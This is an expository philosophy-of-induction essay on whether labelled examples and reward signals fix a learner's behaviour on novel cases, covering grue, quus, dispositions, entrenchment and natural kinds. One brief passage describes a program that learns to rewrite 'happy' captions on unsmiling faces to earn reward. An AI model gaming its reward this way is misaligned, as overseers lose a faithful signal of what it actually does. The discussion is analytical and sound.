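# Do labels and reward signals determine behaviour on novel cases?

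## What a list of labelled cases fixes and what it leaves open

Underdetermination by examples is the gap between a finite set of observed cases and the rule they are meant to teach. A parent points at several dogs and says "dog", or an engineer trains a program on photographs that people have sorted into "dog" and "not dog". In both cases, many different rules fit everything the learner has seen but classify other animals differently. Specifying a goal through rewards leaves the same gap. The philosophers Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke made it famous through puzzles about prediction and meaning. In machine learning, it affects how a trained system behaves in situations that its training did not include.

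The examples alone do not determine what a trained program does with a new case. The program still does something definite, so something besides the examples must also shape its behaviour, and the result may or may not be what the people who chose the examples wanted.

### Extension and intension

The extension of a term is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the condition that decides whether something falls under the term, including things nobody has encountered. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are perhaps alike in extension but differ in meaning. The extensions don't match exactly, because a dialysis patient with both kidneys removed still has a heart. If they did match, a zoologist who sorted every animal on earth by either condition would get the same two groups, and nobody could tell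 from the groups which condition the zoologist had used. The choice of condition would matter only when an animal turned up with one organ but not the other.

An intensional definition states the condition for membership, as in "a bachelor is an unmarried man". An extensional definition lists everything the term applies to. In an ostensive definition, a teacher points at some examples and the learner generalises from them, which is how most children learn "dog". Some writers don't distinguish listing from pointing. Yudkowsky, in *Extensions and Intensions*, explains "red" by pointing to a stop sign, a shirt, a traffic light and some blood. One reader jokingly treated this sample as a complete list, replying that red must be the set of those very objects.

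Some lists are complete. The European Union had 27 member states on 1 January 2021, and a list of their names, with the understanding that no other state belongs, determines whether any state in the world was a member on that date. Without that understanding, the list would leave open whether unlisted states belong. Hitchcock's *Definition* gives an example of a list without it. Defining a corvid as "a crow or raven or jackdaw or jay or magpie" leaves out some members of a family of 120 species. Hitchcock suggests offering the birds only as examples, but the reader then has to work out what else belongs. Even the EU list is complete only for its date, so it contains no information about a state that joins ten years later.

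Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, argued that even a complete survey of the world does not settle a word's intension. He imagined two linguists who study the German of a man named Karl and who agree, for every object in some region, on whether Karl would apply a given word to it. Carnap wrote that even if the region is the whole world, the linguists can still ascribe different intensions to the word. One may enter *Pferd* in the dictionary as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both entries apply to exactly the same real animals.

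Carnap's solution was to ask Karl about possible cases as well as actual ones. The linguist can describe a horse with a horn in the middle of its forehead and ask whether it is a *Pferd*. Carnap was replying to a view he attributed to Quine, that the linguist may pick any property that fits the extension, perhaps the simplest, with no question of right or wrong. The reply seems good as far as it goes, because the two dictionary entries predict different answers from Karl and so are different hypotheses. But Karl's answer about the unicorn is one more labelled case, and two rules that classify horses and unicorns the same way can still classify a winged horse differently.

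### Counting the rules that fit

Let $X$ be the set of all cases and $S$ the set of observed ones. A rule is a function $f$ that assigns each case in $X$ a label, 0 or 1. The specification gives labels only for the cases in $S$, and a rule fits if it matches those labels. If $X$ is finite, each of the $|X|-|S|$ remaining cases can take either label independently of the others, so $2^{|X|-|S|}$ rules fit. For the list of EU members, $S=X$, so only one rule fits. If infinitely many cases are unlabelled, infinitely many rules fit.

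If every function counts as a candidate rule, exactly half of the fitting rules give the label 1 to a novel case $x$, meaning one outside $S$. Flipping a fitting rule's value at $x$ alone gives another fitting rule, so the rules pair off, and one rule in each pair gives $x$ the label 1. Labelling more cases other than $x$, however many, reduces the number of fitting rules but keeps the split at $x$ even.

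Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who works on how to carry concepts over to new situations, described a small example to Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Each picture shows one handwritten digit above another. The training pictures show either a zero above a zero, with the label "zero", or a one above a one, with the label "one". If we treat the possible pictures as four kinds, of which the labels cover two, then $2^{4-2}=4$ rules fit:

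| Rule | Zero above one | One above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the top digit | zero | one |
| Go by the bottom digit | one | zero |
| "One" if either digit is a one | one | one |
| "One" only if both digits are ones | zero | zero |

All four rules sort the training pictures perfectly, and there are only four because we described the pictures the way a person would. Armstrong points out that a program could sort them by any piece of any digit, such as the upper left curve of the zero, which makes hundreds of features. Counting by pixels gives far more possible rules. There are $2^{784}$ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, roughly $10^{236}$. A rule gives each image one of two labels, so there are $2^{2^{784}}$ possible rules, and 60,000 different labelled images would still leave $2^{2^{784} - 60{,}000}$ of them.

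Relabelling the cases does not change the number of rules that fit them. Relabelling can mean renaming the labels, such as writing "chien" for "dog" throughout, or redescribing the same cases in another vocabulary, such as converting a table of temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both are one-to-one translations, so each fitting rule has exactly one counterpart afterwards. (Correcting a wrong label is different because it changes the specification.) A redescription can, however, change which fitting rule is shortest to state, and Goodman's example of the invented colour word "grue" depends on this.

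### Labels and rewards in machine learning

In supervised learning, engineers start with labelled data, which consists of inputs paired with the outputs they want. The program that learns from this data is called the model. It is now usually a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of rules it could learn; for a neural network, this is every function that some setting of the parameters computes. Its inductive bias is whatever leads it to learn one rule rather than another when both fit the labelled data.

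The training distribution describes how probable each kind of case is at the source of the training data. A case can be novel without being unusual. A new photograph of a zero above a zero, for example, was not in the training data, but the same source could easily have produced it. A zero above a one is out of distribution, because the source never produces such pictures. This difference matters for testing because engineers commonly check a trained model on examples they held back, and if those examples come from the same source, all four rules in the table score perfectly.

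Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of labels. An agent, here a program that takes actions, receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards actions that brought higher reward. A reward function assigns a number to every combination of state, action and outcome. The reward signal consists of the numbers the agent receives in the situations it visits. The signal is therefore the reward function restricted to the visited cases, just as the labels on $S$ are the full rule $f$ restricted to $S$. Since a reward can be any real number, infinitely many reward functions fit the signal if even one case is unvisited.

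Rewards also constrain behaviour less tightly than the labels used in supervised learning. A label specifies the output the engineers wanted, whereas a reward scores the action the agent took without specifying what it should have done instead. Two policies can earn identical rewards throughout training and act differently afterwards.

In the same conversation with Filan, Armstrong gives an example for rewards that uses pictures of people. Smiling people have the word "happy" written on the image, and unsmiling people have "sad". As long as the caption matches the face, rewarding smiles and rewarding "happy" captions give the same scores. The program then gains the ability to change the text, and pictures appear of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them. The past rewards are consistent with either a high or a low score for such a picture.

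### Separating and defining

A test can classify every case in one environment correctly and still be a poor guide to what a word means. Armstrong, in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, calls such a test a "distinction". His example is Plato, who allegedly defined humans as featherless bipeds. Diogenes presented a plucked chicken as Plato's man, and Plato added "with broad flat nails". The original phrase did separate humans from the other things people were likely to meet in Athens. Armstrong denies that it was a definition because Plato revised it without considering whether the chicken might be human. Plato had already judged that it wasn't, and he cannot have reached that judgment from his phrase.

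The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) draws a related distinction between extensionally adequate definitions, which have no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate ones, which have no possible counterexamples. If nobody had plucked a chicken before Diogenes did, "featherless biped" may have been an extensionally adequate definition of a human until then. A definition can lose extensional adequacy in this way because somebody can create a counterexample. Armstrong gives the modern parallel of a nail factory. The weight of a factory's output separates productive factories from unproductive ones well enough, until weight becomes the target and managers start making each nail heavier.

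Such tests are still useful. Hitchcock describes how to choose a cantaloupe in a shop by sniffing it, shaking it to feel the seeds move and pressing near the stem. Anyone can check the method by cutting a few melons open. Hitchcock adds that such a procedure is a way to find out whether "ripe" applies, not what the word means.

In Armstrong's main example, someone grows up where every dog is small and black and nothing else of that size is black. The test "Is it small and black?" identifies dogs there without error. Elsewhere, the same test counts black rocks as dogs and excludes white poodles, though a person who had learned "dog" from the original dogs would naturally arrive at the usual concept. Let $E$ be the first environment and $E'$ a larger one that contains it. One can extend the examples to $E'$ directly, or first extract from them a test that works throughout $E$ and then extend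 the test. Armstrong claims that these two methods can give very different results.

Within $E$, though, the concept and the test classify every case the same way. If $S=E$ and $X=E'$ in the counting argument, "dog" and "small and black" are two of the rules that fit. The difference between them depends entirely on the word "natural", and Armstrong acknowledges that he assumes a single natural extension where there could be many. The example shows that classifying every case correctly in one environment does not guarantee doing so in the next, but it does not explain what makes "dog" the better continuation. Armstrong also claims that neural networks typically learn distinctions and that this is why they go wrong outside their training distribution. That claim needs experimental evidence, and the post offers none.

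He also claims that the order in which a learner meets new cases can change the category it ends up with. A learner that again starts with small black dogs, and next meets an environment that also contains wolves and Saint Bernards, might stretch "dog" to cover both. If it adopts the stretched category as its new standard and then meets every kind of animal, it may settle on something like "dog or wolf". Had it gone straight from the small black dogs to the full range of animals, it would have reached the ordinary concept. One reader of *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* found the general claim plausible but not the dog example, and could not think of a better one. That seems fair, since people rarely learn about Saint Bernards and wolves together. Even so, it is clear enough how order could matter. The learner treats its own earlier guesses as if they were labels that somebody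 had supplied. If it always extended the category from the original examples instead, the intermediate environment would make no difference.

### Three questions about a novel case

Whether labels or rewards "determine" behaviour on a novel case can mean any of the following.

- **Does the specification entail a verdict?** This is a matter of logic. The answer is no whenever two admissible rules fit the specification and disagree about the case, and if every function is admissible, that holds for every case outside $S$.
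- **Do the specification and the training together produce a definite verdict?** Usually they do. A trained classifier computes one particular function and gives some output for any input it can take. Which function that is depends on the hypothesis class and the inductive bias as well as on the data, so one has to study the learner to find out.
- **Is the verdict the one that people intended?** Here the comparison is with what the authors of the specification wanted, and knowledge of the learner alone cannot settle it.

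Whether the labels entail a verdict on a new case, whether the learner gives one, and whether that verdict is right are separate questions. A program that learned "small and black" from a set of labelled dogs will call a small black rock a dog, though the labels did not entail this and nobody intended it. A child who learned from the same dogs and correctly calls a white poodle a dog has gone just as far beyond the evidence.

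Sometimes there is no intended verdict to compare with. Carnap gives the example of Karl, whose use of *Mensch* ("human being") has nearly no borderline cases among living animals. Karl hesitates when asked about a creature midway between man and dog, or man and hawk, because he has never had to decide whether the word covers it. Carnap also thought that the concept of intension applies even to a robot. A robot that sorts creatures into human and non-human might well have a sharper intension than Karl's and classify the man-hawk one way or the other. Until Karl or someone else decides what the word should cover, that output neither matches nor departs from what he meant.

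## Grue and quus: rival rules that agree on every observed case

The counting argument shows that rival rules exist, but nearly all the rules it counts are too long to write down. In 1955 Goodman described a rival that fits in one sentence and agrees with everything anyone has observed about the colour of emeralds. In 1982 Kripke described a similar rival to addition. Both rivals are deliberately silly and nobody is tempted to believe them, but it is hard to explain why not.

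### Goodman's emeralds

Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, apply Goodman's word "grue" to objects that are either green and examined before a future date $t$, or blue and not examined before $t$. No object has to change colour to be grue. A green emerald examined last year will still be green and grue after $t$, because it will still have been examined before $t$.

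The argument then goes as follows.

1. Before $t$, people examine 1,000 emeralds and find that all of them are green.
2. Each of these emeralds is green and examined before $t$, so each is also grue.
3. If every examined member of a class has some property, that is a reason to expect the unexamined members to have it.
4. The examined emeralds are all green, so we should expect the unexamined ones to be green.
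5. The examined emeralds are all grue, so we should expect the unexamined ones to be grue.
6. An emerald that nobody examines before $t$ is grue only if it is blue. The same 1,000 stones therefore give us reason to expect that the next stone after $t$ will be green and that it will be blue.

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, presents the two inductions, which each have 1,000 premises and differ in a single word. He says that we must either give up induction or find a relevant difference between the two arguments. Goodman looked for a difference and concluded that step 3 holds only for some predicates, which he called projectible.

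Examining more green emeralds before $t$ does not help us choose between the hypotheses, because each one adds a premise to both arguments. In the counting argument's terms, $S$ is the set of emeralds examined before $t$, and "green" and "grue" are rules that both fit $S$ and disagree only outside it. After $t$, someone can examine a new emerald, see that it is green and reject the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. But this refutes only the version with that date. Versions with $t$ set at any future date still fit every observation.

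### What the evidence does to the probabilities

Let $G$ be the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, $R$ the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue, and $E$ the finding that the 1,000 examined emeralds are green. Bayes's theorem relates the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence (its posterior) to its probability before (its prior):

$$P(G\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E)}$$

The term $P(E\mid G)$ is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the evidence if $G$ is true. Dividing this equation by the matching one for $R$ gets rid of $P(E)$:

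$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

Sober points out in *No Model, No Inference* that the green and grue hypotheses both entail that the emeralds examined so far are green. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, so the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors.

Suppose someone starts with $P(G)=0.2$, $P(R)=0.002$ and $P(E)=0.25$. Observing the 1,000 green emeralds raises the probability of $G$ to 0.8 and that of $R$ to 0.008, so $G$ is still a hundred times as probable as $R$.

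Both probabilities went up, though. Goodman held that green emeralds confirm $G$ but not $R$, and Sober disagrees. If confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability, any finding that was not certain beforehand confirms every hypothesis that entails it. Sober measures the degree of confirmation as the posterior minus the prior. By that measure, green emeralds confirm $G$ more than $R$, but only because $G$ had the higher prior.

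Any reason to prefer $G$ must therefore come from the priors, and Sober doubts that they can supply one. He does not see how a hypothesis can have an objective prior unless some chance process produced the colours of emeralds, and he thinks a subjective prior only describes the person who holds it. Some people would appeal to simplicity, for instance by giving higher priors to rules with shorter descriptions. Sober thinks we prefer $G$ because we hold a theory about the world, perhaps that emeralds share a physical structure and that physical structure determines colour. He accepts that such a theory makes assumptions about unobserved emeralds, and he sees no way to avoid making some.

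Sober also distinguishes support for a generalisation from support for the next case. If an urn is filled with 1,000 balls drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green, and the first 250 balls drawn from the urn are all green, then "All the balls in the urn are green" becomes more probable. But the probability that the next ball is green, he argues, is still 0.5.

In Sober's version, the person puts each ball back before drawing again, which makes his claim not quite right. The same ball can come up twice, and a run of green suggests that the urn contains more green balls than red. After 250 green draws, the probability of another is about 0.6. If the balls stay out of the urn, however, Sober's point holds exactly. After 250 green draws, the probability that all 1,000 balls are green has risen from $2^{-1000}$ to $2^{-750}$, but only because 250 of them are now known to be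 green. Each remaining ball is still as likely to be red as green.

Examined emeralds are evidence about the next one only if there is a connection between them. Sober requires that the evidence and the prediction covary positively, meaning that the probability of both together is greater than the product of their separate probabilities. A shared microstructure would produce such a connection. Without some assumption of that kind, he argues, we cannot say whether the green emeralds support the prediction.

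### The objection that grue mentions a time

Many people's first reaction is that "grue" cheats by mentioning a date. Goodman answered with a second invented word, "bleen", which covers the other two combinations: blue objects that somebody examines before $t$, and green ones that nobody examines before then. For things that are either green or blue, the four words are related like this:

| | Examined before $t$ | Not examined before $t$ |
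|---|---|---|
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

The top row defines something as "green" if and only if it is grue and examined before $t$, or bleen and not examined before $t$. The bottom row defines "blue" in the same way. For people whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" would mention a date. A ban on predicates with dates in their definitions would rule out "grue" in English and "green" in their language.

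The symmetry proves that whether a definition mentions a time depends on the vocabulary we start with, so we cannot identify the projectible predicates from the form of their definitions alone. But being green and being grue may still differ in ways that matter for prediction. A sensor for green things only has to respond to light. Thorn and Schurz imagine a woman called Tamara who has a sensor for grue things, and they have to assume that it combines information about colour and time. Speakers of either language could open up the two sensors and agree about which one contains a clock. The symmetry does not settle whether the clock is a reason not to project "grue".

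Tamara's case also suggests that it doesn't matter which predicate a person detects first. She knows the definition of "grue" but not the date, and her sensor registers every emerald in her sample as grue. She then learns that the time is $t$, works out that all the stones were examined before then, and infers that they are green. Thorn and Schurz conclude that she should expect other emeralds to be green, even though she knows the colour of her sample only by inference.

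A more careful version of the objection concerns how people apply a predicate, not how they define it. The philosopher Richard Swinburne called a predicate qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing the thing's relation to a particular object, event, time or place. When predictions conflict, he gave priority to those that use qualitative predicates. Thorn and Schurz argue that this blocks too many inferences. "Born in France" is not qualitative, yet a random sample from a group is a good guide to how many of its members were born in France. Swinburne's rule cannot favour that inference over one that uses a grue-like, non-qualitative rival to "born in France", because it does not rank non-qualitative predicates against each other.

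They also argue that it blocks too little. Each of the 1,000 examined emeralds can be described so precisely that no other stone fits the description. The predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is blue" can be entirely qualitative, and every examined emerald satisfies it. Anyone who projects it will expect all the other emeralds to be blue.

### Jackson's reply

In 1975 the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed a test that depends on what the emeralds would have been like if nobody had examined them. An examined green emerald would still have been green, since looking at a stone does not change its colour. But it would have been bleen rather than grue, because it would have been green and unexamined. Warren's *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (2021) calls this one of the most popular answers to the puzzle.

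In its general form, the test concerns some property $H$ that all the observed cases share, such as having been examined. The fact that they are all $G$ supports concluding that other cases are $G$ only if the observed ones would still have been $G$ without being $H$. The test also applies to ordinary mistakes. Someone who has seen only cooked lobsters should not conclude that all lobsters are red, because the ones they saw would not have been red uncooked.

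Thorn and Schurz are sympathetic to the idea that a projectible predicate must pass such a test, but they show that passing is not enough. An emerald that fits a very precise description would have fitted it even if nobody had examined the stone. The predicate "fits one of these descriptions or is blue" therefore passes, but it still leads to the conclusion that the remaining emeralds are blue.

Adina Roskies and Christopher Dorst raise a different problem. A person who projects "grue" can assert the opposite counterfactuals, that an examined emerald would still have been grue, and therefore blue, if nobody had examined it. Jackson then needs a reason why he may rely on his counterfactuals but the grue-speaker may not rely on hers.

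Warren thinks the answer depends on what she means by "would have been". If she means what everyone else means, she is claiming that an emerald's colour depends on whether somebody examines it. That is a claim about physics, and we already have a well-supported theory of what colour depends on. Warren sees nothing circular in using that theory to judge a newly invented predicate.

Dorst's grue-speaker is harder to answer because she accepts all the physics we do. On the usual account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, of the situations where A happens, B happens in those most similar to the actual one. She thinks grue things resemble one another, so to her a situation where the unexamined emerald is blue is more like the actual one than a situation where it is green. Warren replies that she no longer means what we mean by "similar" or "would", and that her way of reasoning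 leads to false beliefs. In his example, she concludes in 2020 that the next newly found emerald will be blue, then looks and sees that it is green. Since she agrees with us about the physical facts, she has to admit that she was wrong.

This works against a grue-speaker whose date has passed. It would not have worked before 2020, and someone who prefers 2040 has no failed prediction to explain yet. Warren's appeal to background theory seems much stronger, though he acknowledges that Jackson's test relies on knowledge about unexamined emeralds, and one then has to explain how anyone got that knowledge. Sober reached much the same conclusion from the priors. Both replies favour green because of a belief about what gives emeralds their colour, and that belief is not part of the list of 1,000 green emeralds.

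Thorn and Schurz turn a belief of this sort into an explicit condition called domain stability, which roughly requires that the properties of the objects do not depend on which of them are sampled. They also require random sampling. Suppose that every emerald is green and that the sample consists of the emeralds examined before $t$. Whichever emeralds we draw, all of those in the sample are grue and none of the others are, so projecting "grue" fails for every possible sample, while projecting "green" always succeeds. Someone who believed that all emeralds are grue, however, would deny that domain stability holds for emeralds.

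### Plus and quus

Kripke's example comes from a book about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose that Jones has never added a number larger than 56. (Everybody has some such limit, and a low one keeps the arithmetic easy.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how she can be sure that by "plus" she used to mean addition and not another function, "quus", which Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, defines as Kripke did:

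$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two functions agree on all 3,249 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so they agree on every sum that Jones has ever done. If she meant quus, she should answer 5 to keep using the word as she did before. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild, but it is logically possible. So if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, and the sceptic asks her to state that fact.

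Jones might say that she learned a method, not a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. Kripke's sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless it was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is always 5. The sceptic can ask the same question about any rule Jones offers to explain "count".

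Kripke compared the argument to Goodman's, and *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* objects that his analogies with earlier philosophers sometimes look like identities. But their questions differ. Goodman asks which rule we should project. The unexamined emeralds have some colour, and anyone who digs one up can find out what it is. Kripke asks what makes it true that Jones meant one rule and not the other. His sceptic lets her remember everything perfectly and know every fact about her mind and behaviour that might be relevant, so she has nothing left to discover. Watching her do the sum doesn't help either, because she will say 125 and the question is whether that is the right answer given what she meant.

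For this reason many commentators take the argument to be about whether there are any facts about meaning, not how we know them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) follows that reading but notes that Hannah Ginsborg defends the other one. Applied to labelled examples, Kripke's question is what makes it true that the people who wrote the labels meant one rule and not another that fits the same examples.

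### The dispositional answer

One of the most widely discussed replies is that Jones meant plus because of the answers she was disposed to give. Just as a glass can be fragile although nobody has ever dropped it, Jones can be disposed to answer a question that nobody has asked her. Before anyone mentioned 68 + 57, she was already disposed to say 125. On this view, she did not mean the version of quus that starts to differ from plus at 57. Her dispositions provide information that her record of past sums could not, much as Carnap's linguist learned more by asking Karl about unicorns.

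Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for numbers she could never handle, so that her dispositions fit both functions equally well.

Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary dispositions are not limited in this way. A glass on earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Likewise, we can ask what Jones would say if her dispositions for small numbers could operate on enormous ones. Paul Boghossian replied that the cases differ. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to handle those numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks the real Jones therefore has the potential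 to become world champion. Boghossian seems to be right, since what a vastly altered Jones would say is a poor guide to what the real Jones means.

Kripke's other objection is that dispositions can't account for mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, then he means a function for which 28 is the correct value, and he has made no mistake. Kripke adds that dispositions concern only what a person *would* answer, not what the person *should* answer given what they mean by a word.

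One way to repair the account is to count only the answers people give under good conditions. Warren proposes that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations, when she is not, for instance, drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even then Jones might mean some quus-like function and be giving wrong answers. To exclude every such function, we would apparently have to include in the description of a normal situation that Jones means addition, which is what the account was supposed to explain.

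Jackman's *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* also defends an answer based on dispositions. He argues that Kripke's objections work only against a theory that ties each meaning to a single disposition, and proposes that a person's dispositions as a whole determine what the person means. Smith may be disposed to say that 19 + 19 is 28, but he may also be disposed to take it back after counting out two rows of 19 marbles. This looks like the best way to handle simple mistakes, but it is less clear that it helps with numbers too large for anyone to count or check.

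The objection from mistakes also applies to a trained program. Engineers can find out its dispositions by running it, but if its outputs were the standard of correctness, it could never make an error.

### A thousand correct labels

Suppose a team has put the label "cow" on 1,000 photographs. Each one shows a cow standing on grass, and all of them date from before 1 January 2030. Here are three rules for applying the label:

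- **Animal:** the photograph shows a cow.
- **Pasture:** the photograph shows a large animal on grass.
- **Date:** the photograph shows a cow and dates from before 1 January 2030, or it shows a horse and dates from then or later.

All 1,000 labels are correct by each of these rules. Whether the rules disagree about case 1,001 depends on what it is:

| Case 1,001 | Animal | Pasture | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
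| Cow on grass, 2029 | cow | cow | cow |
| Horse on grass, 2029 | not cow | cow | not cow |
| Cow on grass, 2030 | cow | cow | not cow |
| Cow on a beach, 2030 | cow | not cow | not cow |

The cow on grass in 2029 is a novel case, but all three rules give it the same label. No single photograph can separate all three rules from one another, because there are only two possible labels. Two photographs can, such as the horse on grass in 2029 and the cow on grass in 2030.

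Given the photographs, each rule makes the 1,000 labels certain, so the likelihoods cancel as they did for emeralds. If the team initially thought Animal was ten times as probable as Pasture and a thousand times as probable as Date, it should still think so after seeing the labels.

Jackson's test gives different results depending on which shared property the team picks as $H$. If $H$ is dating from before 2030, Date fails, because the same picture of a cow would not satisfy Date if it had been taken in 2031. Pasture passes, since the cow would still be on grass. To rule out Pasture, the team has to pick the grass as $H$ and ask about the same cow on a beach. But the photographs also all show a cow, and if the team picks that as $H$, Animal fails. The test is therefore useful only to people who already have some idea which shared properties are incidental.

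The team could also ask what its own members meant by "cow". They would presumably refuse the label for the horse on grass and use it for the cow on the beach, whatever the date, so on the dispositional answer they meant Animal. The same people might say "cow" when shown a brown horse at dusk. If everything they are disposed to say counts towards what they mean, that horse is a cow in their sense of the word. They would surely call it a mistake and want to count only answers given in good light or after a second look. But they would choose those conditions because people usually identify animals correctly in them, which already assumes a view about which animals the word covers.

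## What makes some predicates fit for prediction

Sober and Warren both prefer "green" to "grue" because of something they believe about emeralds. Goodman wanted a general way to tell which predicates are projectible. Philosophers have looked for one in the history of language, in human perception, in the structure of the world and in what instruments can measure.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own answer relies on the record of predictions that people have made. To project a hypothesis is to use it to predict a case that nobody has examined yet. A predicate becomes better entrenched the more often people project it, whether or not the predictions come true. Bayne (2017), in *Projection, Entrenchment, and Causation*, collects Goodman's definitions, which amount to this procedure:

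1. Discard any hypothesis that has no positive instances so far, that has a counterexample, or that has no cases left to test.
2. Look for conflicts among the rest. Two hypotheses conflict if neither follows from the other and they give the same thing incompatible properties.
3. When two hypotheses conflict, discard the one with the less entrenched predicate, unless the better entrenched one itself conflicts with something better entrenched still.
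4. Treat whatever remains as projectible.

"All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" both survive step 1. They conflict over any emerald that nobody examines before $t$. Step 3 eliminates the grue hypothesis because people had been making predictions with "green" for centuries before Goodman invented "grue". This history distinguishes the two vocabularies even if they are formally symmetric. In a community that had always projected "grue", the same procedure would eliminate the green hypothesis. Goodman accepted this dependence on habit. He thought we regard certain predicates as projectible because we have been projecting them, not the other way round.

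Goodman treated predicates with the same extension as equally entrenched, so the French word *vert* is as entrenched as "green". Bayne thinks this causes trouble, and gives the example of "geen", which he defines as "green if examined before $t$, and otherwise green". "Geen" has the same extension as "green" and is therefore equally entrenched, but Bayne finds it less projectible. This doesn't seem to be a problem for Goodman, since the two words predict the same colour for every emerald.

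*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) raises more serious objections. Nobody has explained how to count past uses, for example whether an experiment that someone can repeat at home thousands of times a day counts as much as one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. Even if we could count them, relying on past use would favour an old theory with dozens of ad hoc corrections over a simple new theory with unfamiliar terms. Goodman did let a new predicate gain entrenchment from a broader one. If every bag in a stack so far has held marbles of a single colour, one red marble from a new bag is a reason to expect more red ones, even though nobody has projected "marble in this bag" before. This helps less with a new theoretical term like "quark" than with a new bag.

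### Innate similarity and natural kinds

Entrenchment also doesn't explain why people started with "green". In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced the puzzle to an innate sense of which things are alike. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. On this view, "grue" is unfit for prediction because a green emerald examined before $t$ and a blue one examined later do not look alike, whereas two green emeralds do.

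A learner can't get this sense of similarity by counting shared properties. If there are $n$ things and every set of them counts as a property, any two things share exactly $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n$ properties, so two emeralds have no more in common than an emerald and a teapot. Some properties have to matter more than others for two emeralds to be more alike.

Quine thought that natural selection had shaped our sense of similarity to match the regularities of nature. Animals that grouped things badly would have made bad predictions about food and predators and left fewer descendants. But all of that selection happened before $t$, when an animal disposed to look for green berries until $t$ and blue ones afterwards would have eaten exactly what its neighbours ate. One can reply that evolution would probably not have produced a mechanism for tracking the date and preserved it for millions of years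 while it had no effect. That seems right, but it relies on biology that people learned by induction. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy could use whatever science had found out.

Quine also thought that science corrects our innate sense of similarity. A marsupial mouse looks like an ordinary mouse, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Proponents of natural kinds hope that such corrections lead to groups that exist whatever anyone thinks of them, such as the chemical elements. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who was struck that people in the mountains of New Guinea recognised the same species as Western scientists. This agreement suggests that species are such groups, but New Guineans and Western scientists have the same kind of eyes and brains, so an innate sense of similarity would also explain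 some of it.

Shared microstructure is the usual candidate for what makes a kind natural, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes that philosophers dispute this even for chemistry. *Inductive Kinds* describes a looser notion that also covers artefacts. A thinker places objects in a space according to their properties and starts a new kind on noticing a cluster. However, the space contains only projectible properties, so somebody has to exclude "grue" before the clustering begins. Scorzato has a similar complaint about natural kinds generally. He cannot see why "quark" is more natural than many grue-like concepts, except that it appears in our best theories, and that reason assumes we already know which predicates to project.

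### Lewis's natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis held that the difference between "green" and "grue" lies in the world itself. He argued in 1983 that there is a property for every possible collection of things, however miscellaneous, but that only a small minority of properties make the things that share them genuinely alike. The perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge, are the ones physicists look for in a fundamental theory. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

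A definition of "green" in terms of physics would be long, since it has to cover many mixtures of light and probably the human eye. A definition of "grue" would have to include that definition, a similar one for "blue", and a date. The grue-speaker can still define "green" using "grue" and "bleen", but this no longer helps her, because Lewis doesn't let definitions start from those terms.

Lewis used the same ranking to explain what words refer to. Many interpretations fit everything a person has said, and he held that the correct one best balances fitting the person's use with assigning natural meanings. His answer to Kripke's sceptic was that Jones means plus because adding is doing the same thing however large the numbers are, and following quus is not. If the sceptic asks what counts as "the same", Lewis replies that it depends on naturalness. Because use also matters, someone who carefully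 defines "grue" can mean grue by it.

The ranking is little help to someone who has to make a prediction, because people find out which properties are fundamental by doing physics, and physics depends on induction. The ranking also doesn't guarantee correct predictions. It is logically possible that all emeralds are grue, in which case predicting with the more natural predicate would give the wrong answer.

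### Regions in a space of qualities

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors replaced the ranking with geometry. In a conceptual space, each axis is a quality in which things can differ, such as hue or size, and distance represents dissimilarity. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points.

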